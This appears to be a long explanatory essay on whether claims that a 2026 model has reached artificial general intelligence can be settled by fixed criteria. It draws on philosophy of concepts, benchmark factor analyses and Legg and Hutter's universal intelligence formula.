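# Can claims of artificial general intelligence be judged by fixed criteria?

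## The AGI claims of September 2026 and what is in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly the breadth and level of mental ability that people have. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, such as a chess program, which does one kind of thing well and nothing else. People who use the term disagree about which abilities count, which people the machine has to match, and whether matching them is enough. For decades these disagreements mattered little, because no machine came close to qualifying under any definition.

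OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Fried (2026) in the Axios article *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced that AGI had arrived. Others looked at the same model and test results and disagreed. The question is whether criteria fixed in advance could settle a dispute like this one, or whether the verdict always depends on contested judgement, the speaker's interests and how people use the term.

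### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman's own words were more cautious than the headlines. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, cites the Washington Post's report that he left it to each reader to decide whether Astra qualified, and added, "I think we're there." Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes The New Stack's account of the briefing, in which Brockman conceded that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had under the company's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In a longer interview with the newsletter Stratechery, which 卜 summarises in Chinese in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, he said he thought that the previous model, Astra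 or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

The education writer Bauschard (2026) argued in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this is closer to a claim about history than to a test result. People date the smartphone era from the first smartphone, even though it lacked most features of today's phones. Brockman may turn out to be right in that sense, but such a claim can only be judged years later, and no score from launch day could confirm or refute it.

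He did offer evidence. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he stressed Astra's skill at operating a computer as a person does, through spreadsheets, forms and web pages. He also wrote on X that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", meaning that scores had reached the ceiling. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a system has to figure out the goals and how things work without instructions in words. But he gave no rule for deciding whether results like these amount to AGI.

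Huang gave less detail in his post of 6 September, a few short sentences that Duprey (2026) reprints in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*. The post credits Nvidia hardware for Astra's training, states that AGI has arrived, congratulates OpenAI and promises another 400,000 processors. Eleven days earlier, on an earnings call, Huang had said that for many tasks AGI was already here, and then that all such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". He told investors it mattered more that AI did useful work, that its output was profitable, and that more computing power would bring more profit. He had also declared AGI in March, pointing to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The headline is fair about his commercial interest, but that interest doesn't make his claim false.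 The better reason for giving his post little weight is that it contains nothing anyone could check.

The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, examined both men's statements a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

OpenAI's charter, which Franzen (2026) quotes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has also used a looser definition, systems "generally smarter than humans". Brockman could have argued that Astra met either definition. Bauschard did apply the charter's definition, but he found that the public evidence did not yet show superiority at most economically valuable work, and settled on "proto-AGI".

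### The replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, responded on the day of the launch in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called the model impressive and said it vindicated ideas he had pressed for years, because it seemed to build explicit symbolic models of the puzzles it was solving. But he denied that success on ARC-AGI proved AGI, despite the test's name, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had got an early look at Astra.

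The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, took a similar position. It called Astra's scores, close to 100% under one software set-up and about 63% under another, meaningful progress, but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one of many parts of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems. He was confident that people would find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

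Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not believe that Astra is AGI, but for a different kind of reason. She rejects the claim on the grounds that no definition or measure is stable enough to judge Astra against. Taken literally, this would leave no basis for either asserting or denying that Astra is AGI. Her argument can therefore show at most that Brockman's claim is unfounded, not that it is false.

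None of these critics disputed the score, but on 8 October Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported later challenges to it. Independent researchers and benchmark creators warned that Astra's record results owed more to heavily optimised prompts than to general intelligence. By then OpenAI had abandoned the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, which do not bear directly on whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

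In November the results got much stronger and the terms changed again. AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), published on 27 November, asked in its headline about the Singularity, the supposed point at which machine progress outruns human understanding and control. One sentence in the article said both that a "post-human Singularity" was not yet here, since people still set the research agenda, and that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". Like the September announcements, the article declared that a threshold had been crossed without saying where it lies.

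### How the meaning of the term moved

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a discussion of fully automated military production and operations. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg reintroduced and popularised it around 2002. Most of the field was then working on narrow, practical problems, and the few who still wanted to build thinking machines adopted the label. Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that people who talked about building such machines in the 1990s got a reputation as cranks. His group expected machines to reach the human level and then surpass it, and he still calls that level "an arbitrary point".

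The line between human and machine intelligence has since moved in both directions. Whenever programs mastered something new, such as chess, Go or conversation, researchers stopped counting it as intelligence and redrew the line to keep people and machines on opposite sides. This is called the AI effect. Musser thinks the leading companies are now trying to erase the line. Meanwhile, many people have come to use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, or even consciousness.

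Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, objects to that last change. He and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived with the language models of the time. They distinguished how general a system is from how good it is, which the September claims conflated. Unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, an early language model was barely articulate but general, because it could do things that nobody had directly trained it to do.

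Agüera y Arcas argues that training on one task, guessing the next word of a text, can produce generality because a model has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world to guess well. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system which masters it gains a much broader capacity. Evidence from people complicates this idea, since patients with brain damage can lose their language and still do mathematics or play chess. He replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models, and that these models can use other software where they are weak.

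Even if Agüera y Arcas is right about all of this, AGI arrived years before Astra only if the word requires nothing more than generality. Someone who also requires human-level performance can accept all his premises and still say that the models of 2023 fell short. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read less, and would learn better. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does what he could do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Further testing could tell Agüera y Arcas and Bach more about Astra, but they disagree mostly about which of its features matter.

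### What a fixed standard could be

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A threshold is the score at which the answer changes from no to yes. An operational definition ties both to a word by specifying which procedure and which result decide whether the word applies. A benchmark alone yields only a score, so measuring Astra's performance more precisely would not settle whether it is AGI. Among other results, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a research-level mathematics test, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions.

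Many tests for AGI have been proposed, but the AGI Society concludes that none is generally accepted. Its list includes Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person; Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen; and Nils Nilsson's proposal to test machines on human jobs.

People who ask for a "fixed, objective" standard may want any of three things: a standard written down before anyone judges the system, one that leads independent judges to the same answer, or one that tracks a property the system has or lacks regardless of what anyone thinks. A standard can meet one of these demands without meeting the others.

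A driving test shows the difference between fixing criteria in advance, getting examiners to agree, and establishing whether a candidate is safe. In the road test, the examiner works from a list of faults published beforehand. One fault might be undue hesitation, and two examiners in the same car can disagree about whether a pause at a roundabout was undue. Every marker of the multiple-choice theory test would reach the same total, but a candidate who has memorised the answers can pass it and still drive dangerously. Both tests are meant to assess how likely the candidate is to crash in the next year. That likelihood doesn't depend on what the examiner writes down, and no examiner can observe it directly.

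OpenAI's charter definition resembles the list of faults. It has been in writing for years, but readers can still argue endlessly over what "most economically valuable work" includes. An ARC-AGI-3 score is more like the theory paper. Testers can agree on the score once they have settled the software set-up, but Marcus and Walsh object that the score does not measure general intelligence. Agüera y Arcas appeals to a property that language models had in 2023, whether or not anyone noticed, but he has no test for it that Bach would accept.

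### Four views of the dispute

On the measurement view, tests can settle AGI claims because general intelligence is a property that systems have or lack regardless of what anyone thinks. An example is the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed for agents of any ability and speed. It places an agent in a series of computer-generated environments and scores how well it adapts. On this view, the evidence that counts is performance across a range too wide for special preparation to explain. The view is right only if general intelligence is one thing, or at least something that one scale can capture. Walsh doubts this, and thinks the "general" in AGI probably means that there will never be a single test.

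The conventional view requires only that people choose a standard for some purpose, which then settles the question. The closest example in the September argument was a list of ten tasks on which Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had bet at the end of 2024. They specified in advance that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, and Marcus pointed to the list when Brockman and Huang made their claims. Judging the claims this way takes the text of the agreement and a count of successes. A strict conventionalist would go further than "strong evidence" and treat eight successes as simply what the parties had agreed to call AGI. The difficulty is that the agreement binds only the people who made it, and Brockman and Huang were not party to it.

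Johnson's remarks can be used to argue for the social view, on which verdicts about machine intelligence depend on contested values, interests, institutions and usage. She points out that what counts as economically valuable varies with wages, regulation and whatever a society chooses to reward, and that the charter's wording ranks output above care or ethical judgement. She also objects that "smarter than humans" does not specify which humans, at what tasks, or with which tools. The evidence for the social view comes from the wording of definitions, the history of the term, and who gains when a claim succeeds. The main question is whether contested choices enter only when someone writes the definition or also at every later stage. If they enter only in the definition, the social view amounts to a warning about definitions, and a conventionalist can accept all of it. Johnson herself may not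 go further than that, since her complaint that no measure is stable enough sounds like a wish for a better one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took the deflationary view in a podcast interview shortly before the launch, calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". On this view, people should drop the label and discuss specific abilities, because little depends on whether a system is called AGI. Bauschard's advice to schools is similar, since a system can make schools' assumptions obsolete without meeting every philosopher's definition. Huang's remarks to investors were also deflationary.

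Dismissing AGI milestones is sensible, but those who try find it hard to do consistently. Huang made his announcement eleven days after calling such milestones senseless, and Siegler observes that Altman joined Brockman in presenting the moment as one that people would look back on as AGI's arrival. Musser credits the AGI label with steering trillions of dollars of investment, and as long as it does, people will want to know whether the claim is true.

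### The steps of a verdict

Between the idea of AGI and an announcement that it has arrived lie several decisions, and people can part company at any of them.

1. Concept: what general intelligence is, and whether it is one thing at all. Bach and Agüera y Arcas already differ here.
2. Definition: the words that turn the concept into a requirement. OpenAI had at least two on record, and they are not equivalent, since a system could outperform people at most paid work without being generally smarter than they are.
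3. Test: the procedure that produces evidence, and the system that undergoes it. Within days of the September claims OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra had found it, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society cautioned that abilities spread over several systems are not thereby abilities of Astra.
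4. Judge: whoever, or whatever, turns performance into a result. This may be a scoring program, an expert panel or, on Brockman's proposal, each reader.
5. Rule: the result that suffices for a yes, and whether anyone fixed it before seeing the scores. Marcus and Brundage had such a rule. Brockman and Huang gave none.
6. Declaration: the announcement itself, and the standing of the person who makes it. In September that was the president of the company that built the model, and then the head of the company that supplied its chips.

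## Whether general intelligence is one thing that a standard could capture

Two people can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. If general intelligence is a single property, at least one of them is mistaken, and a good enough test could show which. Some scholars deny that there is any such property. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compares it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things. In a post that 4 gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) quotes, she calls general intelligence an outmoded concept that refers to nothing real. The psychologist Alison Gopnik also denies that it exists, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

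Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks take the opposite view in a Nature commentary, summarised in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They think today's systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, once people clear away some confusions and compare machines with humans fairly. Their opponents can reply that no standard is neutral, so calling one "reasonable" already favours some values over others. Philosophers have given two main arguments for that reply.

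### Gallie's seven conditions

Competent speakers argue endlessly about words such as "art", "democracy" and "a Christian life". In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the British philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) held that no argument can settle some of these disputes, even though the parties have respectable arguments and evidence. In his view, neither of the usual explanations fits such disputes: that the parties want different things and use their arguments as a cover, or that they are using one word in two senses and need only separate them.

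His model is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. Each team bowls in its own style, relying mainly on speed, direction, height, swerve or spin. The title goes to the team that plays best, but there are no points and no official judges. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following. Supporters of the other teams admit this but still call their own team the champions.

Gallie set seven conditions for a concept of this kind, and "intelligence" meets some better than others. The first is that people use the word to credit someone with a valued achievement. They use "intelligent" this way in ordinary speech, and Brockman credited Astra with such an achievement in the announcement. Even people who fear AGI credit its builders with the same achievement.

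The achievement must also have parts, even though people value it as a whole. Reasoning, memory, learning and language all look like parts of intelligence. A psychologist who thinks one underlying quantity drives them all might disagree, so whether intelligence meets this condition depends partly on evidence.

Third, people must be able to rank the parts differently without contradicting themselves, and they can. Agüera y Arcas puts breadth first, Bach puts learning from little data first, and OpenAI's charter puts paid work first.

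Gallie's fourth condition is that the achievement be "open", meaning that new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it in ways nobody can specify in advance. The AI effect looks like an example, but researchers may only have corrected a mistake about evidence, without changing their concept of general intelligence. They once took skill at chess as a sign of general ability, and then learned from chess programs that it was not.

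Fifth, each party must know that others contest its use of the word and at least partly understand their criteria. Brockman's hedges at the launch show he knew that others contested the word's use.

The sixth and hardest condition is that all the parties derive their use of the word from an original example, or exemplar, whose authority they all accept. Gallie added it to answer the objection that supporters of fast bowling and supporters of straight bowling may simply admire different things. If every team's style descends from one earlier team, and everyone agrees that this team showed how to play, then the supporters are competing over the same thing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), which proposes a procedure for comparing definitions of AGI, finds several of Gallie's features in "intelligence" but leaves open whether the word has a shared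 exemplar.

Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, gives reason to doubt that the human mind, the obvious candidate, is the right sort of exemplar. He compares contested words with words like "water". People fixed the meaning of "water" by pointing to samples, and it applies to whatever is of the same kind. "Christianity" also goes back to something in history, but on his account it applies to whatever is the rightful heir of that thing. The Christian right and left in the United States, he argues, cannot just pick two new names and part ways, because both claim the inheritance.

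Human minds are samples of general intelligence, and a machine does not inherit anything from them in this sense. If these samples fix the meaning of "general intelligence", then Astra has it only if Astra is of the same kind as they are. There may be one such kind for researchers to discover, as chemists discovered that water is H2O. Or the samples may belong to several kinds at once, as water is both H2O and a clear liquid that quenches thirst. In that case the term is ambiguous, and people can resolve the ambiguity by separating its senses. Neither outcome would make general intelligence an essentially contested concept.

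AI research, on the other hand, is a tradition with something to inherit. Its founders set out in the 1950s to build thinking machines, and whoever completes their project will gain prestige and investment. Marcus's response to Astra fits Evnine's account well, because he denied that Astra was AGI but still claimed it as a victory for his side in a long quarrel over how to build AGI. The claim "we have done what the field set out to do" therefore has a shared exemplar, but it is much harder to find one for the claim "this system has general intelligence". People who announce AGI tend to treat these two claims as one.

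Gallie's last condition is that competition over a concept plausibly develops the original achievement as well as anything could. Evnine thinks this holds only in exceptional cases, because people in a serious dispute seldom regard it as beneficial. Rival ideas of intelligence have probably led AI researchers to write a wider range of tests than a single school of thought would have, but nobody has shown that the dispute over the word "AGI" has a similar benefit.

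"Intelligence" is therefore an imperfect fit, and even a perfect fit would still allow some neutral verdicts. Suppose one team bowled faster and straighter than all the others, with more height, swerve and spin. The other teams' supporters would have to call it the best, however they ranked those qualities. Their rankings affect the verdict only when each team is strong in some respects and weak in others.

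### Describing and praising at once

The other argument against neutral standards doesn't depend on an exemplar. It starts from what philosophers call thick concepts, which people use to describe and evaluate at the same time. *Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) adopts the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's definition, under which facts guide people in applying a thick concept, applying it licenses conclusions about what ought to be done, and interests and values determine what falls under it. The paper's example is wellbeing. Researchers can ask people how they judge their lives or record social and behavioural indicators, and they need some view of what is good for people to choose between these methods.

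*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) applies the argument to IQ tests and AI benchmarks. Calling someone intelligent both praises them and makes a factual claim about their abilities, so anyone who writes an intelligence test has to decide which abilities it should cover. Binet and Simon developed the first IQ test in 1905 to help institutions find pupils with learning difficulties, and a test with another purpose might reasonably have covered other things. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) finds similar choices in definitions of AGI. Some definitions leave out physical skills, while others, such as Wozniak's coffee test, require them. The paper treats the choice to include or exclude these skills as a judgement about which tasks are valuable.

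The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel had already given a reply in 1961, which Alexandrova and Fabian discuss. A scientist who calls an animal anaemic may be making what Nagel called an appraising judgement, that the animal is in a bad way, or only a characterising one, that it meets an agreed definition of anaemia. Nagel thought that scientists could and should confine themselves to characterising. Pekka Väyrynen goes further and denies that thick concepts are evaluative in themselves, holding that speakers merely tend to convey an evaluation when they use them.

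Nagel's reply weakens the objection. Doctors have a cut-off for anaemia because they care about health, and a different cut-off would change who counts as anaemic, but nobody's values affect how much haemoglobin is in a blood sample. If intelligence is like this, values affect how people write the standard but need not affect how they apply it, which is all the conventional view requires. However, anaemia is defined by a measurable quantity, and it is not obvious that intelligence has anything comparable.

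### Blurred borders and agreed ones

A word can also be vague without being contested in Gallie's sense. *When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) draws this distinction for teachers of medicine. People who disagree about whether a man is tall usually agree that only his height matters. They are unsure where to draw the line, but many men are still clearly tall.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point about AGI in June 2026 by comparing it with driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Someone driving up from Los Angeles may not be able to say exactly where the Bay Area begins, but Los Angeles is still outside it, San Francisco is inside it, and the driver is getting closer. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* extends the idea with the example of a holiday in New York. While the trip is far off, "New York" is precise enough to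 plan with. The travellers start arguing about whether they meant the state or the city, and which Broadway theatre, only as the trip approaches. By this reasoning, people argue so much about AGI now because it is close.

That inference works only if the places in dispute are near one another, as most Broadway theatres are. Helen Toner, the AI policy researcher to whom Irving was replying, doubts that the definitions of AGI are similarly close together. If machines had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, they might have met all the common definitions at about the same time. Their abilities have instead grown unevenly, so they could meet one definition long before another. She points out that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. Irving is right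 that there can be clear cases on either side of a blurred border. But his comparison does not show that "AGI" refers to only one thing, and Toner's evidence suggests that it refers to several.

People can agree on a sharp boundary for a blurred category and have good reasons for where they put it. In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, a body beyond Neptune that turned out to be more massive than Pluto. It was hard to justify calling Pluto a planet and Eris something else. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted to define a planet of the solar system as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last requirement because it shares its region with many other icy bodies.

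The astronomers' definition of a planet was a convention, but they did not draw the line at random. Each of the eight remaining planets dominates its orbit by a wide margin, and Pluto does not come close. Still, they could have drawn it elsewhere. An earlier draft would have given the solar system twelve planets. Only members in the hall could vote, a few hundred out of roughly nine thousand. Many planetary scientists care more about a body's geology than about its neighbours, and still call Pluto a planet. It is a fact about the solar system that Neptune dominates its orbit and Pluto does not, but the astronomers had to decide that this mattered more than geology.

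### Replacing a loose word with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described the general method in 1950 and called it explication. Someone starts with an imprecise concept and replaces it with an exact one that will do its work better. The new concept has to meet four requirements:

1. Similarity. It must be close enough to the old concept to take its place where that matters, but it need not match in every case. The zoologist's "fish" excludes whales, which people used to count as fish.
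2. Exactness. There must be explicit rules for using it. Brun (2016) mentions the mineralogists who follow Friedrich Mohs, on whose scale one mineral is harder than another if it can scratch it.
3. Fruitfulness. It must help people to discover and state general truths. Physicists gained a great deal when they replaced "warm" with temperature, because temperature appears in so many laws.
4. Simplicity. This is only a tie-breaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, it comes in once a concept has satisfied the other three.

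Several researchers have applied the four requirements to definitions of intelligence. Pei Wang uses them to judge working definitions in *A General Theory of Intelligence Topics*. Joseph Chen (2026), at the University of Tokyo, uses them to assess six definitions, including IQ testing, reward optimisation and learning efficiency, to find one that treats people and machines alike.

It can be hard for a standard to be exact and also stay close to the ordinary meaning of general intelligence. A score on ARC-AGI-3 is exact, but its critics find it too far from that meaning. Carnap warned that some psychological concepts may have no adequate numerical replacement, in which case the best available substitute would be a ranking or a classification.

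Fruitfulness also depends on what the concept is for. Brun distinguishes re-engineering concepts for theory from re-engineering them for other purposes, and people mostly argue about AGI for other purposes. An economist may want to know when machines could replace most workers, and a regulator may want to know when a developer should face new duties. A psychologist may want the quantity that best predicts success at unfamiliar tasks. All three could explicate "AGI" well and still disagree about when it arrives, and none would have a better claim to the unqualified term than the others.

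So somebody has to pick the purpose. Alexandrova and Fabian describe three ways for researchers to handle such a choice. They can turn the thick concept into a technical term and drop the evaluation, make the value judgement themselves and argue for it, or use a legitimate political process to involve the people whom the measure will affect. Alexandrova and Fabian prefer the third, and they tried it by defining "thriving" together with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity. *We Should Not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* replies that this approach fails because its supporters assume a basic premise without justifying it. OpenAI made the value judgement itself when it wrote its charter.

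The choice of purpose would matter much less if a single quantity accounted for all the abilities people care about. The economist, the regulator and the psychologist would then be measuring the same thing in different ways.

### A common factor in people and in AI models

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. The opposite was possible, since time spent on vocabulary might have come at the expense of arithmetic. Spearman proposed that a single general factor, which he called *g*, explains the correlations.

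To measure such a factor, statisticians find the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variance, or spread, between the people tested. With five tests, the best sum would capture about a fifth of the variance if the scores were uncorrelated, and all of it if they were perfectly correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in people it typically captures 40 to 60%. The paper also cites evidence that bears on the worry about who chooses the tests. Psychologists who independently built test batteries to measure apparently different abilities found general factors that correlated above 0.95 with one another.

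Psychologists agree less on what causes the correlations. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test might draw on many small abilities, and that any two tests would correlate because the abilities they drew on overlapped. More recently, others have suggested that abilities become correlated by helping one another develop. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that factor analysis cannot distinguish between these accounts, because they all predict much the same correlations. This matters a great deal for the measurement view, because only Spearman's account gives intelligence a single underlying thing to measure, comparable to haemoglobin.

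Researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by Ilić and Gignac, has the largest sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a similar analysis of newer models. Krakauer analyzed the 19 models for which he had scores on all five of his main benchmarks.

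| Analysis | Test-takers | Tests | Variance the main factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, as Krakauer summarises the research | many samples | many batteries | 40–60% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, raw scores | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 19 models | 5 | 77% |

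The statistical methods differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but each analysis found one dominant factor. The research group Epoch AI relies on a similar idea in its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single scale. The existence of the index is not further evidence for a common factor, because the calculation would give every model a score even if ability had more than one dimension.

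The higher percentages also don't show that models have more general intelligence than people. A common factor looks larger when the test-takers differ greatly in overall ability. In a group aged from four to twenty-four, for example, the oldest would beat the youngest at nearly everything, and one factor would explain almost all the variance. Krakauer's sample has a somewhat similar spread, from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to the much stronger reasoning models that began to appear in late 2024. He therefore estimated how quickly scores on each benchmark rose over time, removed that trend and analysed what was left, much as IQ testers compare children with others of the same age. The factor's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations between benchmarks stayed positive.

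Progress over time is therefore not the whole explanation, but shared training data could be. The models learned from overlapping internet text, and their developers tuned them with the same well-known benchmarks in mind. A company with better data could produce a model that scores higher on every test. Model size could have the same effect. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, had higher general scores, although the gains diminished with size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three main factors. The largest, for comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

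Removing the time trend cannot test for the problem of shared data that Krakauer raises, because two models released in the same month may have learned from much the same text. A better test would compare models of equal size and training budget that had learned from separate bodies of text. If the correlations disappeared, the common factor would be a result of how companies happened to build models in these years. While that factor lasted, a buyer who knew that a model did well on nine benchmarks could still expect it to do well on a tenth.

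The general factor may already be weakening. In Krakauer's data, one factor explains 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. He thinks developers had stopped using the same approach and begun to specialise. But seven models per group is a very small sample, and he found no statistically reliable second factor in any period he could test.

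Krakauer also finds signs of trade-offs when he subtracts the common factor from the scores. What remains on one benchmark tends to be high where the remainder on another is low, with an average correlation of −0.24. Most of this follows from arithmetic, because all five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor. Each model's five remainders must therefore add up to about zero, and their average correlation must be near −0.25 even if no ability was gained at another's expense. His finding that competition mathematics goes with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic with programming, is more informative.

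Ilić and Gignac are cautious about what their factor measures and prefer to call it general achievement. Krakauer reports that they found a good match with crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill someone has already acquired. They found little evidence of fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems. That distinction matters more to Bach than to Agüera y Arcas.

Even if a general factor held up against all these objections, it would not show where AGI begins. On Krakauer's scale the weakest model in the sample scores 0 and the strongest scores 100, and neither score is tied to human performance. The method also detects only differences between test-takers, so it would find no general factor among a thousand copies of one brilliant person, who would all get the same scores.

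### Uneven abilities

A strong common factor is also compatible with very uneven abilities. For example, every model could be far better at algebra than at counting the objects in a photograph, while better models are better at both. The two abilities could correlate perfectly across models, and each model would still have uneven abilities compared with a person. So the studies of AI models do not address Toner's concern about the gaps within a single system. Krakauer's five main benchmarks cover only general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, so they cannot show whether the common factor extends to physical skill or to learning on the job over several months.

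People's abilities vary together closely enough that an examiner can infer a good deal from a few tests. Someone who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly follow a recipe. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against applying this inference to machines. An excellent score on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad ability, and a bizarre mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. This counts against Brockman's appeal to ARC-AGI-3. It counts equally against Walsh if he expects failure on a few tasks that an eight-year-old can do to show that a system lacks general intelligence.

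A system that matched people in every ability on anyone's list would pass however critics ranked those abilities. A system with uneven abilities would fall short under many rankings. Suppose that it can prove new theorems but cannot make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. A judge who has to say yes or no must decide how much making coffee matters, and knowing the correlation between two benchmarks does not help with that decision.

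## Mathematical definitions that leave no role for human opinion

If a formula covered every possible task and fixed the weight of each, everyone who applied it to the same system would get the same number, even if they disagreed about how much a task such as making coffee matters. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed such a formula in *Universal Intelligence*. Shane Legg had helped to popularise the term AGI a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter had worked out the mathematics of an ideal learning agent. They looked for what experts' definitions of intelligence had in common, settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and translated each part of that phrase into mathematics.

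### Universal intelligence, term by term

An agent is anything that receives signals and responds with actions, such as a program, a dog or a person at a keyboard. The environment is whatever it interacts with. In each round, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent chooses an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward for correctly guessing how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. With fair coins it should always guess one head, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a machine, like a dog, may not understand instructions.

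The agent's universal intelligence is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
- μ is an environment, and Σ means that the terms are added up over every environment a computer could simulate. Chess is one of them, and so is the coin game.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. This spares them from choosing how much to discount later rewards, which they wanted to avoid because they were after a single definition with no adjustable settings.
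- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long random string has high complexity, because a program can do little better than contain the whole string.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, based on Occam's razor, the rule that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and predicts 10 is following this rule, since a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next.

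The scores mostly agree with intuition. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the maximum score, but no computer could run it. It considers every computable environment that could explain what it has observed so far and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

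This looks like a standard without a judge because no examiner selects the tasks, program length determines how much each one counts, and the formula does not mention people. Legg and Hutter described their measure as objective and "in no way anthropocentric". They wondered whether people would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms, since the human brain is specialised for human senses. If people don't, a machine could match a person on this scale without being what most people would call AGI.

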